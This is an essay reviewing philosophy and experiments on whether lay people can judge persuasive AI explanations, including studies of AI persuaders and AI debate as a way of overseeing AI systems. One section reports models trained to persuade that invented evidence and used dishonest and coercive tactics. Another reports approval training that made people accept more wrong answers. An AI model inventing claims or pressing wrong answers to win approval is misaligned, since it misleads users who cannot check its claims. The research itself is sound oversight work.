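These limits protect only a listener who understands how the persuader produces the evidence. Suppose the judge thinks that one innocent defendant in ten gets an incriminating result, when the real figure is three in seven. The judge expects 30 guilty and seven innocent people among those with incriminating results, and so is 81% confident that each of them is guilty, but only half are. A prosecutor who knew about the mistake could give all 100 defendants an incriminating result and, until the judge noticed, get every one of them convicted.

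The judge might notice the problem by counting the results. If they expect 37 incriminating results in every hundred and get 60, they should suspect that the investigation is less accurate than they thought. They can draw this conclusion because they know what share of defendants are guilty. A patient who finds nearly every answer convincing cannot draw the same conclusion, because a system that was nearly always right would also convince them nearly every time.

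Most users of AI systems are closer to the mistaken judge than to the informed one. They know roughly that companies want people to like the answers, but not how often a false answer would have convinced them. A patient who is unsure can average over the possibilities. If true claims convince the patient 90% of the time and false ones 30%, or true claims 98% and false ones 90%, and the two cases are equally likely, then the averages are 94% for true claims and 60% for false ones. Being convinced should therefore raise the patient's confidence in a claim from 50% to about 61%. This is a reasonable response to uncertainty, but the result is only as good as the patient's guess about the two cases.

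### Evidence chosen by an interested party

A persuader can mislead without saying anything false, by choosing which facts to mention. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, gives the example of a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with each equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky says that the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose what to report. Three possible rules give very different answers:

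| How the speaker chose | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Picked those three flips in advance and would have reported them however they landed | 89% |
| Reports three heads, picked at random, whenever there are at least three | 59% |
| Reports every head and never mentions tails | 6% |

Suppose a speaker sees ten coin flips and truthfully names three that landed heads. If the speaker always names three heads when possible, the report is weak evidence about the coin's bias, because even a coin that lands tails two times in three gives at least three heads in ten flips about 70% of the time. If the speaker always names every head, the listener can infer from the same report that the other seven flips were tails.

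A system that will mention a few supporting facts for almost any diagnosis is like the speaker who always names three heads. It could truthfully say that the patient's red cells are small but leave out a high red-cell count, which would suggest thalassaemia trait. The patient should ask how likely the system would be to find three such facts if the diagnosis were wrong.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, a reader called g suggests comparing the argument with what an equally skilled arguer would produce if the evidence were evenly balanced. Belief should rise if the argument is better than that and fall if it is worse. The expected standard is high for a language model, so an argument that would be impressive from a neighbour may be only average from a model. The patient would also need to judge how strong the argument is, which is difficult without medical knowledge.

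In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) study people who try to influence a decision by providing verifiable information. They find that a decision-maker may get all the relevant information even from a single interested party, if the decision-maker thinks strategically and is well informed about the relevant facts and the party's preferences. For example, if a buyer knows that a seller could prove a car had passed its inspection, the buyer can treat silence as a sign that it failed. A patient who knew that the red-cell count mattered could draw a similar conclusion if the system did not mention it. But silence is harder to interpret when the speaker may have missed the information, as a system might if it could not read that line of the photograph.

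This method fails for decision-makers like the patient. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between interested parties is not generally enough to help someone who is unsophisticated or poorly informed. It can help if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, and the decision-maker may then need little or no prior knowledge. This supports the idea behind debate between AI systems, since one system wins only if the other loses.

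Yudkowsky makes a similar point about courts, where one side or the other has a motive to present each piece of evidence. Two hired arguers are then almost as good as one honest inquirer, but only when there are two possible answers. If one system argues for iron deficiency and another for thalassaemia trait, both might have reason to leave out signs of a third condition.

Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing unwelcome evidence because it was selected. People who have already taken a side probably know its best arguments, so a new argument from the other side should still count against their view. The warning about selected evidence applies to someone who is hearing about a question for the first time and from one side only, as the patient is.

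### Declining to follow an argument

If false arguments are as convincing as true ones, a lay person can refuse to be moved by either. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends this policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay reposted in 2019. As a young man he read a book of pseudohistory by Immanuel Velikovsky and found it obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, until the replies to them convinced him again. Reading other cranks finally helped, because their theories contradicted one another and yet each seemed practically proven. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to accept what professors of archaeology believed.

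Alexander justifies this with the same reasoning as the likelihood ratio. If a false argument sounds as convincing as a true one, being convinced is no evidence, and he should keep the belief he started with. But he goes further when he refuses to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the argument is right. A ratio of 1 leaves a belief unchanged, so it gives him no reason to become certain if he wasn't before.

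His method of reading incompatible theories lets lay people learn how gullible they are without becoming experts. The patient could ask a system, in separate conversations, for the best case for iron deficiency, for thalassaemia trait and for anaemia caused by long-term inflammation. If all three were convincing, the patient would learn not to choose between the diagnoses by how convincing each case is. This test is inexact, because a system that argues for a diagnosis on request may be more or less convincing than one that gives a wrong diagnosis by mistake.

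The policy has drawbacks. Alexander acknowledges that the people who can discover that a basic, unquestioned belief is wrong are those who never learn to distrust arguments. He applies the policy mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and he trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. The policy also leaves the lay person dependent on what they already believed. Alexander could fall back on the professors, but the patient has no earlier opinion about the blood test worth keeping and still needs a doctor's opinion or a record.

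### Experts with interests of their own

Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, argues that philosophers of testimony have concentrated on the wrong cases. Their standard example is a stranger giving directions, who has no special knowledge and no reason to mislead. But much of the testimony people rely on comes from salespeople, lawyers, doctors and politicians, in what Guerrero calls "strategic expertise contexts". In these contexts, the expert knows far more about the subject than the listener, both are aware of this, and their interests differ enough to give the listener some reason for doubt, even if the expert is not trying to mislead.

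Guerrero argues that in such contexts a listener has no default right to believe what the expert says, and does not gain knowledge just by believing an expert who has it. Even if this expert is right and sincere, the listener could easily have met one who was not, and would have believed that one too. This argument resembles Pritchard's about safety, but concerns human experts. Guerrero concludes that the listener must investigate the source and its incentives before believing it.

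According to Guerrero, a good coach would train an expert to answer every objection confidently, even when the expert had no real reply. Because the listener cannot judge the content, Guerrero sees virtually no limit to how well such coaching can work. Training an AI system on human approval could have the same effect without anyone intending it.

Telling listeners about the expert's interests does not solve the problem. If customers already know that every mechanic wants them to pay for repairs, they learn nothing new from disclosure. A patient likewise learns little from reading that an AI company wants satisfied users, because its competitors want the same thing.

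Guerrero thinks lay people can be justified in believing an expert who has both a record of success that they can observe and a record of intellectual honesty. Signs of dishonesty include misquoting opponents, refusing to release data and repeating claims after others have refuted them. Either record alone is usually not enough, because the expert could still be insincere or incompetent. An AI system's honesty record would include, for example, how often it claims to have read files it did not open. Guerrero warns that the records lay people need often do not exist, or are hard to find or understand.

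Another solution is to align the expert's interests more closely with the listener's, as when a lawyer is paid only if the client wins or a negligent doctor has to pay damages. Guerrero notes that this can fail if the reward depends on the wrong thing. Executives whose pay depends on the share price may commit fraud to raise it. Training a model to earn approval carries a similar risk, because approval is easier to measure than truth.

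### Whether training to convince is a defeater

Suppose the patient believes the diagnosis of low iron and then learns that the developers trained the system to convince its users. That discovery could be a defeater, by weakening the connection between the explanation and the truth, even though it is no evidence that the patient has enough iron.

How much a belief should weaken when a patient learns that the system was trained to convince depends on what supported the belief. Suppose a patient began with even odds and assumed that false claims would convince them only 30% of the time. On learning that true claims convince them 98% of the time and false ones 90%, their confidence should fall from 75% to about 52%. If they also knew beforehand that the system was right 95% of the time, their confidence should fall only from 98.3% to 95.4%, because the discovery removes most of the support that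 the explanation gave but none of the support from the system's record. A patient who had allowed for the training from the beginning has nothing to revise.

A system's being trained to convince is also a weaker defeater than the blindfold in Goldman's example of the man describing passing cars. The blindfolded man cannot track the cars' colours, but a system trained to convince may still base its diagnosis on the blood values. Goldman adds that facts about a speaker can strengthen a belief as well as weaken it. A listener has more reason to believe a sophisticated mathematical claim from someone they recognise as a mathematics professor than from a nine-year-old child. Learning that haematologists rewarded the system only for correct diagnoses could likewise strengthen the patient's belief, even if the training also made the system more persuasive.

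Internalists and externalists disagree mainly about whether the patient was justified before the news arrived. An internalist would say that a patient who had good reason to assume a wide gap between true and false claims was justified in being 75% confident, even if the gap was in fact narrow. An externalist who looks at how reliably conviction leads to truth would say that the explanation never gave the patient much justification, though the patient did not know this.

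After the news, most internalists and externalists would tell the patient to be less confident. Internalists would say so because the patient now has access to a reason for doubt, even if this system in fact rarely convinces people of anything false. A strict externalist could say that the explanation still justifies the belief in that case, but many externalists think a belief loses its justification when the believer has good reason to think its source unreliable. Evidence that false diagnoses still convince patients only 30% of the time would remove the reason for doubt and restore the explanation's support.

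The patient also has to apply this doubt consistently. *The Inconsistency Critique* objects to people who dismiss an AI system's claims to have feelings as a product of training but accept its denials, even though training shapes the denials too. Similarly, a patient who rejects a worrying diagnosis because the system "was trained to convince" must be equally suspicious if the same system says the blood results are nothing to worry about.

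## Whether lay people can tell right AI explanations from wrong ones

A patient who finds an AI explanation convincing needs to know how often a wrong explanation would have convinced them too. Researchers can measure this by having a language model argue for right answers in some conversations and wrong answers in others, then counting how often people accept each. People have usually accepted right answers more often, but the gap has depended heavily on what they already knew.

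### A quiz with paid persuaders

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people online for a quiz. The 888 quiz takers each answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. The others chatted with either a person or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the right answer on about half of the questions and the wrong answer on the rest. The human persuaders also earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

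| Persuader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| Human | 85.1% | 35.4% | 2.4 |

Someone who began with even odds and then accepted Claude's answer should have been about 66% confident in it, compared with 71% for a human persuader's answer. Claude was more persuasive than humans for both right and wrong answers, but its advantage was larger for wrong ones, so being persuaded by Claude was weaker evidence that the answer was right.

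Quiz takers who worked alone were right 70.2% of the time. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Claude did each about equally often, so people who listened to it were right about 69% of the time on average, no more often than those who worked alone.

This also means much of the likelihood ratio came from what people already knew. Someone who knows the answer to a trivia question will accept it and reject the alternative, however good the explanations are. The patient knows almost nothing about red blood cells, so the ratio is probably lower for them.

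People's rejection of an answer was stronger evidence that it was wrong than their acceptance was that it was right. They rejected 54.3% of Claude's wrong answers but only 11.4% of its right ones, so an answer they rejected was probably wrong.

In a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, people accepted 91.9% of right answers and 34.7% of wrong ones. With human persuaders on the same types of question, people accepted 89.8% and 28.2%. They were therefore 2.6 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one from the model, and 3.2 times as likely from a human. Both ratios are higher than in the main comparison, but being persuaded by a human was again better evidence that the answer was right.

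### Questions that people cannot answer alone

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used 30 questions on which people do no better than guessing. Most were about physics or probability. One asks whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. Participants answered all the questions and rated their confidence, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered again. The adviser, usually GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned.

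Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which a model argued against a person's first answer and the model's earlier accuracy could not bias the comparison. People switched to the model's answer 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so a person's switching would justify raising confidence in the model's answer from 50% to only 53%.

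The gap was wider among people who had been sure of their first answer. The researchers measured confidence from 0 (a pure guess) to 100 (certainty). They estimate that among people at 50, a model could correct 83% of those who were wrong and mislead 82% of those who were right. Among people at 90, it could correct 77% and mislead 60%. A patient with no firm view about the blood test resembles the less confident group, for whom being convinced was almost no evidence that the explanation was right.

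The conversations also made people feel that they knew the answer. In the first experiment, 123 students finished by discussing a question they had been very unsure about. Their average confidence rose from 21 to 76, while their accuracy fell from 51% to 47%.

In the fourth experiment, some participants talked to another participant instead of GPT-5. Human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with right answers and 33% with wrong ones, while GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. Human advisers were therefore 2.0 times as likely to succeed with a right answer as with a wrong one, compared with 1.2 times for GPT-5. The gap between right and wrong answers was not significantly larger for people than for GPT-5, but the difference was in the same direction as in the quiz results. Human advisers who had to argue for an answer they had rejected succeeded 74% of the time if it was right and 26%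 if it was wrong. People seem to find it hard to defend a falsehood they do not believe, which gives their listeners some protection.

### Whether the reasons themselves help

In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues also tested what happens without an explanation. Some of the 420 students had a conversation with the model, while others saw only a message naming one answer as correct. The last question was the one each student had been most confidently right about, and the model's answer to it was always wrong. Adding an argument more than doubled the share of students who gave up a correct belief, from 17% with the message alone to 42% with the conversation.

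The earlier questions in the same experiment give more support to Leefmann and Lesle's view that explanations justify belief. Among students who did not learn the correct answers as they went along, those who had conversations accepted 81% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones, while those who saw only the message accepted 25% of right answers and 32% of wrong ones. Arguments made students more likely to accept both kinds of answer, but the increase was much larger for right answers.

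This comparison is less reliable than the pooled one, because each student heard only right answers or only wrong answers on these questions. On the first question, the gap in conversations was only 65% to 59%. Students also started out highly confident in their answers to these questions. The result suggests that an argument can help people tell true claims from false ones when they have firm beliefs to test it against.

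### Learning from mistakes

A listener might still learn which system to believe by noticing the errors each one makes. Jones and colleagues had the model argue for the right answer in either all or none of a student's first four conversations. Half of the students were told the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many of the students who had conversations then accepted a wrong answer to the last question.

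| | Model previously right four times | Model previously wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Feedback taught students to distrust an unreliable model, but it also made students with a reliable model easier to mislead. Without feedback, the model's reliability made no statistically significant difference. A patient who has a blood test for iron a week later gets useful feedback, but someone who asks why a relationship failed or what caused a war may never get any.

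The feedback did not show students why the model had been wrong. In the first experiment, students who had seen it make four mistakes rated honest error and deliberate misleading as about equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. Guerrero wants lay people to consult separate records of an expert's competence and honesty, but the students could not tell which one the model lacked.

People who already know some of the answers can partly supply their own feedback. As Liu and colleagues' quiz went on, Claude's success at persuading people of wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while its success with right answers did not fall significantly. Quiz takers who stayed highly confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it followed Claude 72.6% of the time before this happened and 60.5% afterwards. Their caution was sensible because Claude was arguing for wrong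 answers half the time, although Magnus warned that a chatbot's accuracy on familiar topics is a poor guide to its accuracy elsewhere.

### Inaccurate claims that listeners do not notice

The largest of these studies, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, mostly about UK policy questions. AI systems shifted people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters included four world champions and had spent about eight hours researching the issues. In a separate test, an AI system was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

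Opinions about policy are not right or wrong in the way that quiz answers are, so these results do not give a likelihood ratio. But the researchers used automated web searches to check the factual claims in the arguments. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with changes of opinion.

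These correlations suggest that facts and figures should not make a patient trust an explanation more, unless the patient can check some of them. Because they are only correlations, they do not prove that a false claim persuades as well as a true one.

The effect on opinions was also short-lived. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. Even conversations that supplied many reasons had only a small lasting effect, although Leefmann and Lesle expect beliefs based on reasons to be more stable than beliefs based on trust.

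### Training a model to persuade

The models in these experiments argued for whatever the researchers told them to, without being specially trained to do so. Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that training models on human approval can make people accept more wrong answers. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded models almost entirely for changing a listener's mind.

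The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify claims a prosecutor had invented. A larger language model played the juror and reported how likely it was to convict after each of three exchanges.

A sceptical juror started at 10%. Before training, the two prosecutors raised this to 59% and 47% on average. After training, both raised it to 96%. Over the same period, invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The models also invented more when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they had not been trained for.

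Kamenica and Gentzkow's rational judge could not have responded as this juror did. If 10% was the right starting figure, a rational juror's beliefs would still have averaged 10% across all the cases.

Some of the models' invented claims seem to have been mistakes rather than lies. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether these invented claims were true, models with more training were more likely to answer yes. Asking a system to confirm its own claims may therefore help a user less after such training.

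Wei and colleagues tried several repairs:

- **Instructions and honest examples.** Telling the models which tactics to avoid and training them on honest conversations reduced dishonest and coercive tactics at first. Once the reward for persuasion took effect, the models soon returned to them.
- **Penalties.** Subtracting reward for each such tactic reduced their number by 57% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one. With honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini as well, the reductions were 72% and 61%. The models became more persuasive than before training, but less so than when the reward was for persuasion alone. Dishonesty was harder to reduce than coercion.
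- **Practice at spotting inventions.** The models became almost perfect at recognising invented claims but used dishonest and coercive tactics about as often as before.

The experiment shows that a developer who rewards only persuasion can get dishonesty without asking for it, and that penalties remove only part of that dishonesty. It does not show how well people would separate true claims from false ones, because the prosecutors always argued for conviction and the juror was a machine.

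Small developers can also do such training. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a model with about three billion parameters to persuade other models, and it became about as persuasive as much larger models.

### Explanations and the evidence behind them

An AI system's own mistakes may be less convincing than wrong answers it has been instructed to defend. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) used a model's own mistakes. They asked 208 people to judge eight verdicts from an AI fact-checker built on Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model. One claim it checked was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Participants saw each verdict with the system's stated certainty, and could click to read two documents it was based on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

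Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, others an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and others no explanation. The verdicts were right half the time.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 2.1 |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 1.9 |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 2.2 |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Participants separated right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, and the explanations had little effect on how well they did. They said they had used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more often than any other source of information.

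The explanations made participants less likely to open every document. In the group without explanations, 83% did so, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Everyone could read the evidence, so the experiment does not show how people would have done with an explanation alone, which is closer to the patient's position. Jones and colleagues found much smaller gaps when people had only the model's argument.

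Outside a laboratory, people may not read the evidence even when it is one click away. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to check the source.

The same paper considers systems that display their reasoning before they answer. It argues that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence", which resemble human deliberation, encourage people to see the system as able to think. On this account, people defer to the system when they also believe it is more competent than they are. The paper does not claim that seeing a system as able to think necessarily makes people defer to it. People know that other humans can think, but would not let most of them calculate a dose of medicine.

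The argument is plausible, but it is not experimental evidence. Jones and colleagues' comparison of conversations with bare messages lends it some indirect support, since students deferred more to a model that gave reasons. But those reasons were arguments addressed to the student, and seeing the model's working might affect people differently. The paper recommends that users not ask models for reasons at all. That goes too far if the reasons contain something the user can check, such as a haemoglobin figure that the system has misread.

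### Newer models and better records

More capable models have since replaced all the models used as persuaders and explainers in these experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuaders included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and Wei and colleagues compared their trained models with GPT-5.5. Later models make fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder to notice.

Jones and colleagues observed one such change, in how often models back down. Across their experiments, the models abandoned a wrong answer in 8% of conversations but a right answer in only one of 1,467. If a model backed down, then, listeners could be almost certain that it had been defending a wrong answer. Listeners to GPT-5 never got this rare clue, because it did not back down in any of its 702 conversations. On the same questions, the older GPT-4.5 had backed down 4.6% of the time when its assigned answer was wrong.

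As systems become more accurate, a lay person who accepts only convincing answers may do worse than one who accepts every answer. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and people accept its right and wrong answers at the same rates as they did Claude's in the quiz. Out of 100 answers, they would accept about 84 of the 95 right ones and reject about three of the five wrong ones. They would be right 87 times, compared with 95 if they accepted every answer.

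At these rates, accepting every answer is the better policy once a system is right more than about 83% of the time. With the pooled rates from Jones and colleagues' harder questions, the threshold is about 60%. People would probably accept more answers from a system they knew to be reliable, which would narrow the difference between the two policies.

Doubt is still useful if it leads people to have an answer checked instead of rejecting it. In the example with 95% accuracy, about 20% of the answers that failed to convince people would be wrong, compared with under 3% of those that convinced them. A patient who doubts the explanation about small red cells has good reason to ask for an iron test, but not to conclude that the diagnosis is false.

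## Whether debate brings lay judges closer to the truth

People often accept a single AI system's wrong answers nearly as readily as its right ones, especially when they know little about the subject. Researchers have tested whether debate helps by counting how often lay judges choose the right answer afterwards. Debate usually helps people, but how much seems to depend on whether the debaters can show the judge evidence.

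### How researchers test debate

A useful test of debate needs a judge who knows less than the debaters, and a question whose answer the researchers know. One way to get both is to hide a text from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters read a science-fiction story and argued about a question on it. The judge had not read the story and could rarely guess the answer, because the events were invented. The debaters could show the judge short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. Other researchers give everyone the same question and use debaters that know more about the subject than the judge.

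In either design, the researchers usually assign one debater the right answer to defend and the other a wrong one. They compare the judges' accuracy with that of people who get no help, or with that of judges in consultancy, where the judge questions a single adviser who defends an assigned answer. That answer is wrong half the time.

Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human approval, where raters cannot tell true answers from false ones. But most people use systems that are right more than half the time, so consultancy makes listening to one adviser look worse than it usually is.

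In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), judges accepted 84% of a consultant's right answers and 63% of its wrong ones, and were right 60% of the time overall. Had the consultant been right nine times in ten, the same acceptance rates would have made the judges right 79% of the time, which is better than the 70% they achieved after debates. The debate figure would have stayed the same, because one debater always defends the right answer and the other the wrong one.

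### Stories the judge has not read

In the first experiments, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people debate for one or two turns. Neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024).

Michael and colleagues used longer debates and recruited debaters from New York University's debate team. Judges saw only about 3.5% of the story in an average debate, but they were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% after a consultancy. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. These consultants had no opponent with an incentive to quote the passages they left out, so the judge had to guess what was missing.

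Many of the judges' errors came from stopping too soon. In a quarter of the mistaken verdicts on debates between people, the judge had ended the debate after one round, before either side could answer the other. These judges would have done better to continue, even if they had no doubts left.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right about as often after debates (78%) as after consultancies (80%). GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges at the time. They reached the right answer more often when it defended the wrong one (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

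*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported better results with a later model, GPT-4-Turbo, on questions about similar stories. People were right 60% of the time without help, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read the transcript, so the benefit came from the debaters' arguments and quotations.

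### Why persuasive debaters can help

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the systems were. In the strongest version, the system wrote 16 arguments and another model picked the one most likely to convince the judge. Most of these tests used AI judges. The judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters became more persuasive.

A more persuasive consultant can get both its right and its wrong answers accepted more often. In a debate over two answers, the judge accepts exactly one, so more persuasive debaters cannot raise the acceptance rates of both right and wrong answers. They make the judge more accurate only if the added skill helps the debater defending the right answer more than it helps the opponent.

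With the hidden stories, greater skill helped the side with the right answer more. A skilled debater with the right answer can find the passage that settles the question. An equally skilled opponent can only use passages that look helpful out of context, and the other side can supply the context. Khan and colleagues read every case in which a human judge chose wrongly. In 67% of the wrongly judged debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly, which more skill could correct. In 74% of the wrongly judged consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer, and a more skilful consultant would presumably hide it better.

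This advantage depends on the debaters having something to quote. AI judges became less accurate when the debaters could argue but not quote. They were most accurate when the debaters could only quote, so the arguments around the quotations helped the wrong side more than the right one.

The evidence that people respond in the same way is weaker. Khan and colleagues had people judge debates by two models less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo, and the judges were less accurate than they were with GPT-4-Turbo. But they were about equally accurate with both models, even though AI judges had found one much more persuasive than the other. People and AI systems seem to find different things convincing. The effect may also depend on the task. Kenton and colleagues, who used only AI judges, found a weaker effect when they added questions in science, mathematics and logic.

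A judge should also be careful about choosing the better-argued case. In an earlier study (2025), Carro and colleagues had AI models debate questions with no settled answer. The models were more persuasive when they defended positions they had favoured beforehand, but their arguments for positions they had not favoured were rated higher in quality. If the same happens with factual questions, the better-argued case may be the one the model would reject.

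### Ten unfamiliar topics

Most questions people ask an AI system have no hidden story that settles them. For their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as exascale computers and the 3D printing of human organs. They wrote ten pairs of statements for each topic, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false statement is that the country paid for research into such flights and gave up because the flights were not viable.

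The 507 participants took part in five versions of the experiment. In the main one, 92 people picked a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and picked again. Each copy made three arguments of up to 100 words. Another 80 people questioned a single copy that defended one of the statements.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, a statistically significant improvement. After the consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The groups started from different levels, so it is more informative to look at who changed their minds:

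| | Began wrong and switched | Began right and switched |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

After a debate, people who had been wrong were more than three times as likely to switch answers as people who had been right. After a consultancy, the two were about equally likely to switch. Random guessing doesn't explain the debate group's improvement. It would tend to improve the results of people who started below 50%, but it would also have made those who began right switch as often as those who began wrong.

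The final accuracies tell us less. They differ by nine percentage points, which could easily happen by chance in groups of this size.

The judges' confidence was a poor guide to which procedure had helped them. On a scale from 0 to 100, it rose from 58 to 68 after the debate and from 57 to 73 after the consultancy, even though the consultancy did not improve their accuracy.

Carro and colleagues had also asked about each topic in general, for example whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Among people who answered that general question wrongly, accuracy on the specific statements rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so they were still wrong more often than right. Among those who answered it correctly, accuracy rose less, from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was statistically significant on its own.

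A further 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, because 58.4% is close to the main group's 57.6%. But 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing, and the uncertainty in the difference between the groups runs from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people learned anything about the topic beyond the debated statement.

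### What 57.6% is worth to one listener

Random guessing would be right half the time on these questions. If a judge's verdict is right 57.6% of the time, its likelihood ratio is about 1.4, so someone who was undecided before the debate should be about 58% confident in the verdict. That is more than the 53% that was reasonable after Jones and colleagues' conversations with a single AI adviser, but the verdict is still weak evidence.

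With 92 judges, a standard 95% confidence interval for this figure runs from about 47% to 67%. The experiment is good evidence that debates improved these people's answers, but much weaker evidence that the improved answers were better than a coin toss.

A listener may do better by noticing how the debate affected them. Of the 23 people who changed their answer, 19 ended up right, compared with 34 of the 69 who kept theirs. The exact figures mean little, because the groups are small and these people were wrong unusually often at the start, but they suggest that a change of mind after hearing both sides deserves some weight. High confidence was also a good sign. In a larger set of people who had read debates, 74% of those whose confidence was at least 75 were right, compared with 61% overall.

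Carro and colleagues also tested several language models as judges. When the researchers gave them no false beliefs to act on, the models picked the true statement about 80% of the time before seeing any debate. A person who asked one of these models and accepted its answer would probably have been right much more often than the people who read a debate.

### Judges who have already taken a side

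People often come to a question with an opinion. Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people, half who accepted mainstream scientific views about COVID-19 and half who were sceptical of them. The participants judged specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block airborne bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o acted as debater or consultant and could cite relevant sources.

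Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. The mainstream group gained about seven points from debates and lost about as much from consultancies. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of their consultancies, compared with 9% of their debates. The sceptics improved with both procedures, with no statistically significant difference between the two.

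Generally sound views did not protect people from a single persuasive adviser. A person can be right that masks work without knowing how well cloth masks compare with surgical ones.

Judges' confidence was also more accurate after debates than after consultancies. The Brier score measures the average squared gap between someone's stated probability and the truth, so lower is better, and a person who always said 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, slightly better than always saying 50%, but 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse, because they were so often sure of wrong answers.

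### When the adviser is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a situation closer to ordinary use. They told 192 people that an AI model was usually but not always right, and gave each person four questions, on medicine, contract law, evidence law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's own answer was right on three of the four. All participants could question the model, and half first read its arguments for both answers, a sort of debate with one statement on each side.

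People improved substantially after talking to the model, from being right 55% of the time to 71%, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted its answer. Those who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but reading the arguments did not significantly increase how much people improved.

The arguments made people less inclined to follow the model in general. This helped them when the model was wrong but led them to miss some right answers when it was right. With a model that was right three times in four, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

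Across both groups, people found the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several of its replies.

### AI systems as judges

Researchers often use language models as judges because human judges are slow and expensive, and because developers would need automatic judges to train AI systems on large numbers of debates. Results with one kind of judge do not reliably hold for the other.

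Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on nine sets of questions. When the researchers assigned the answers to be defended, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all nine. Debate clearly improved on a judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When the consultant could choose which answer to defend, it chose the right one for 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, and judges that heard it were often at least as accurate as judges that heard a debate. Judges that heard a debate were still much better at noticing when the system had chosen the wrong answer.

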